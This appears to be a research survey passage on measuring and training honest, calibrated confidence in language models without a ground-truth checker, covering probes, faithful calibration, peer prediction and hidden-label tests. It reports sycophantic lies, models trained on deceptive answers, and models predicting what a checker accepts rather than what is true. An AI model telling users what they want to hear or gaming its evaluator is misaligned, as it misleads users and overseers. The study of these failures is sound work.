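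Translating a complicated internal representation into a plain answer could be harder for a language model than predicting what a checker will say. Language models start out by learning to predict what people write, and "most websites say it is safe" is a very simple model of a checker.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for signs that confidence training uncovers something already in the model. They trained a model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated the average accuracy as its confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

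Guo and colleagues then examined the hidden states at the point where the model writes its confidence. Before training, these states led to high stated confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. Afterward, they led to low confidence for many wrong answers, though the model's representations changed little overall. Training the model to flag doubtful steps during its reasoning changed the later layers much more. They conclude that training on a final confidence sharpens a structure that the pretrained model already had.

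The small change in the representations supports that conclusion. The plots of the final layer are weaker evidence. They show the states ordered from low to high confidence after training, but the model produces its stated confidence from these states, so some such order is almost inevitable. The experiment also cannot show what the existing signal represents, because on questions with a reliable answer key, the model's own credence in an answer is the same as its estimate of whether the key lists it as correct.

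In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make models more honest by describing in each training prompt how good the evaluator is. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's one-digit sum was right. During training, the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum varied between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the prompt stated the amount. When the prompt stated a reward of 0 after training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs showed no such gain.

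The test was easier than the problem it represents. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, so honesty scored highest whenever agreeing earned less than 1. The model had therefore practiced under evaluators who rewarded the truth, but no such evaluator provides training examples for claims beyond human expertise.

### Looking inside the model

A probe on hidden states might detect the model's credence even when the model's stated confidence follows the checker. But developers usually train probes on labels too, and a probe can learn to detect whether people accept a claim as easily as whether it is true if the two always coincide in the training data.

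Tests on known lies suggest that this is a practical difficulty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on one of five kinds of factual statement worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds of lie together worked well on every kind, so the model does have some general internal sign of truth, but finding it required labeled examples of the sycophantic lies. Post-training had also made the internal pattern for these lies less like the pattern for other falsehoods.

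*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight existing linear probes and attributes the differences between them mainly to their training data. One probe trained on bare factual statements could struggle when the same model was holding a conversation. A developer who wants to probe a model's view of a contested question has no labeled examples of such questions to add to the training data.

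### Agreement with the model's own uncertainty

Faithful calibration is a different approach that compares stated confidence with the model's own uncertainty instead of with an outside truth. Researchers usually measure that uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times. If the model answers that the antibiotic is safe eight times out of ten, the faithful confidence is 0.8. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that, without special instructions, language models do a poor job of matching their stated confidence to their uncertainty.

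Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for it directly, in a method they call RLMF:

1. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence after each sentence.
2. Software estimates the model's own confidence in each sentence from how well its sampled responses agree.
3. The reward is higher when the stated number is close to this estimate. It also includes terms for correctness, ordinary calibration and format.
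4. The model predicts what share of its stated numbers are faithful. If it predicts 0.9 and the real share is 0.6, its self-judgment scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.
5. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training gives extra weight to those with better self-judgment.

The table shows averages over ten question sets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score compares whether the answer was right with the confidence estimated from agreement, not the stated number.

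| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same rewards, without steps 4 and 5 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same rewards, without steps 4 and 5 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Both models ended up more faithful than GPT-5, which scored 0.61 with special prompting. But a model can faithfully report an inaccurate confidence, which misleads the reader. Adding the self-judgment steps made Llama more faithful but worsened its Brier score to 0.26. Stating 41% confidence for every answer would have scored better, at 0.24.

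Suppose a model answers each of 100 medical questions ten times, always repeats its answer to a given question, and gets 70 of the questions right. Its faithful confidence is 100% and its calibrated confidence is 70%. Gaps of this size occurred in Ni and colleagues' tests of agreement on factual questions.

Measuring faithfulness this way cannot settle whether a model is reporting a credence or predicting a verdict. If training has taught the model to repeat what the websites say about the antibiotic, all ten samples will repeat it, and a stated 100% will count as perfectly faithful. Agreement among samples still counts as behavior in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. The tested version of RLMF also used an answer key for part of its reward. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

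Models may also describe themselves without drawing on their own state. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the model that gave them. The models gave very similar descriptions when asked again, so consistency is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The paper did not test confidence in particular answers, but its result resembles Xiao and colleagues' finding that one model can often predict another's correct answers about as well as its own.

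### Peer prediction

Economists have long studied how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. One method, peer prediction, scores each person's answer by how much it helps predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

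ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer)

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 1.10. If it lowers the estimate to 0.05, the score is −1.39. Each participant's total adds up the scores from all such pairings. The method assumes that someone who understands a hard problem can often foresee the mistakes others will make, while someone who doesn't understand it cannot foresee the right answer.

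Qiu and colleagues rely on a theorem that assumes all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to one another. Under that assumption, no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, so honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A second theorem assumes a large and varied pool of models instead of shared beliefs. Neither theorem covers participants that coordinate their lies.

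In the experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it next on 120,000 pairs of answers, to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and this training used no answer key. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

The method did worst in the subjects where a checker is hardest to replace. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher in most comparisons.

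Even without deception, the method can reward a mistake that most models share. Suppose three models repeat the websites' advice on the antibiotic and a fourth reports the bleeding risk. The expert gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 before seeing another model's answer, 0.9 after seeing a "safe" answer and 0.5 after seeing the warning. When the method scores answers against one of the "safe" answers, another "safe" answer gets 0.12 and the warning gets −0.47. The warning would not lower the estimate in this way if the expert had the beliefs that the theorem assumes, which include that models that recognize such a risk are usually outnumbered, but a very small language model is unlikely to have that belief.

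Peer prediction also ranks answers but doesn't give the probability that any of them is true. A developer would still need labels to turn its scores into calibrated confidence.

### Tests that hide the labels of hard questions

Researchers can simulate the lack of a checker by training on easy questions, or without any labels, and using the answers to hard questions only for the final test. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test methods for getting true answers out of a model. For example, one probe learned only from statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then had to recognize correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

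The researchers argue that earlier tests were too easy, so they added difficulties that would arise in real use. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

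Another test, directly relevant to confidence, mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments that have no agreed answer, such as claims about what the government ought to do. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgments scores in the middle. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8. But mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in every method's scores, so the methods scored the value judgments about as decisively as the mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly.

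These methods tend to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, which may not be truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows this limit with a deliberately impossible task. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but nobody told the model this rule, and the paper's label-free method did no better than guessing. In the antibiotic case, whether most sources make a claim may be more prominent in the model than whether the claim is true.

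Hidden-label tests are the closest available substitute for measuring calibration on questions that no one can check, and they can show that a method is unreliable. A good result is less conclusive, because the tests use only questions that people were able to answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no labels exist, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

### From forecasting to judging one's own work

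A model that forecasts elections well may still be badly calibrated about its own research, even though forecasting looks like the best training for open questions because no expert has to supply the labels. A wrong assumption can spoil both an experiment and the model's judgment of it, whereas a mistaken view of an election doesn't change the vote. Forecasting sites also supply thousands of resolved questions, while few research projects ever get a clear verdict.

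*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* offers some evidence for this doubt. The study tested about ten models with a range of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and measured their accuracy in forecasting and in reviewing academic papers. The correlation between the two was zero, so prompts that helped with one did not tend to help with the other. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward improved both calibration and discrimination in forecasting. But across all the kinds of training tested, about half of the attempts to transfer a gain to a different measure failed to help or did harm.

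The comparison varied prompts, not training, and reviewing other people's papers differs from judging one's own work. A direct test would be to train a model on resolved events, have it state how likely each of its own research findings is to hold up, and then try to replicate every finding.

The same work describes a check that needs no labels. A sound reasoner cannot predict which way its view will change, because if it could, it would already have made the change. If a model that starts at 70% usually ends its reasoning nearer 90%, and one that starts at 30% usually ends nearer 10%, its reasoning is biased toward its initial view. A developer can run this check on a forecast for 2060 or on a research judgment. But a model that starts at 95% and never changes its estimate will pass.
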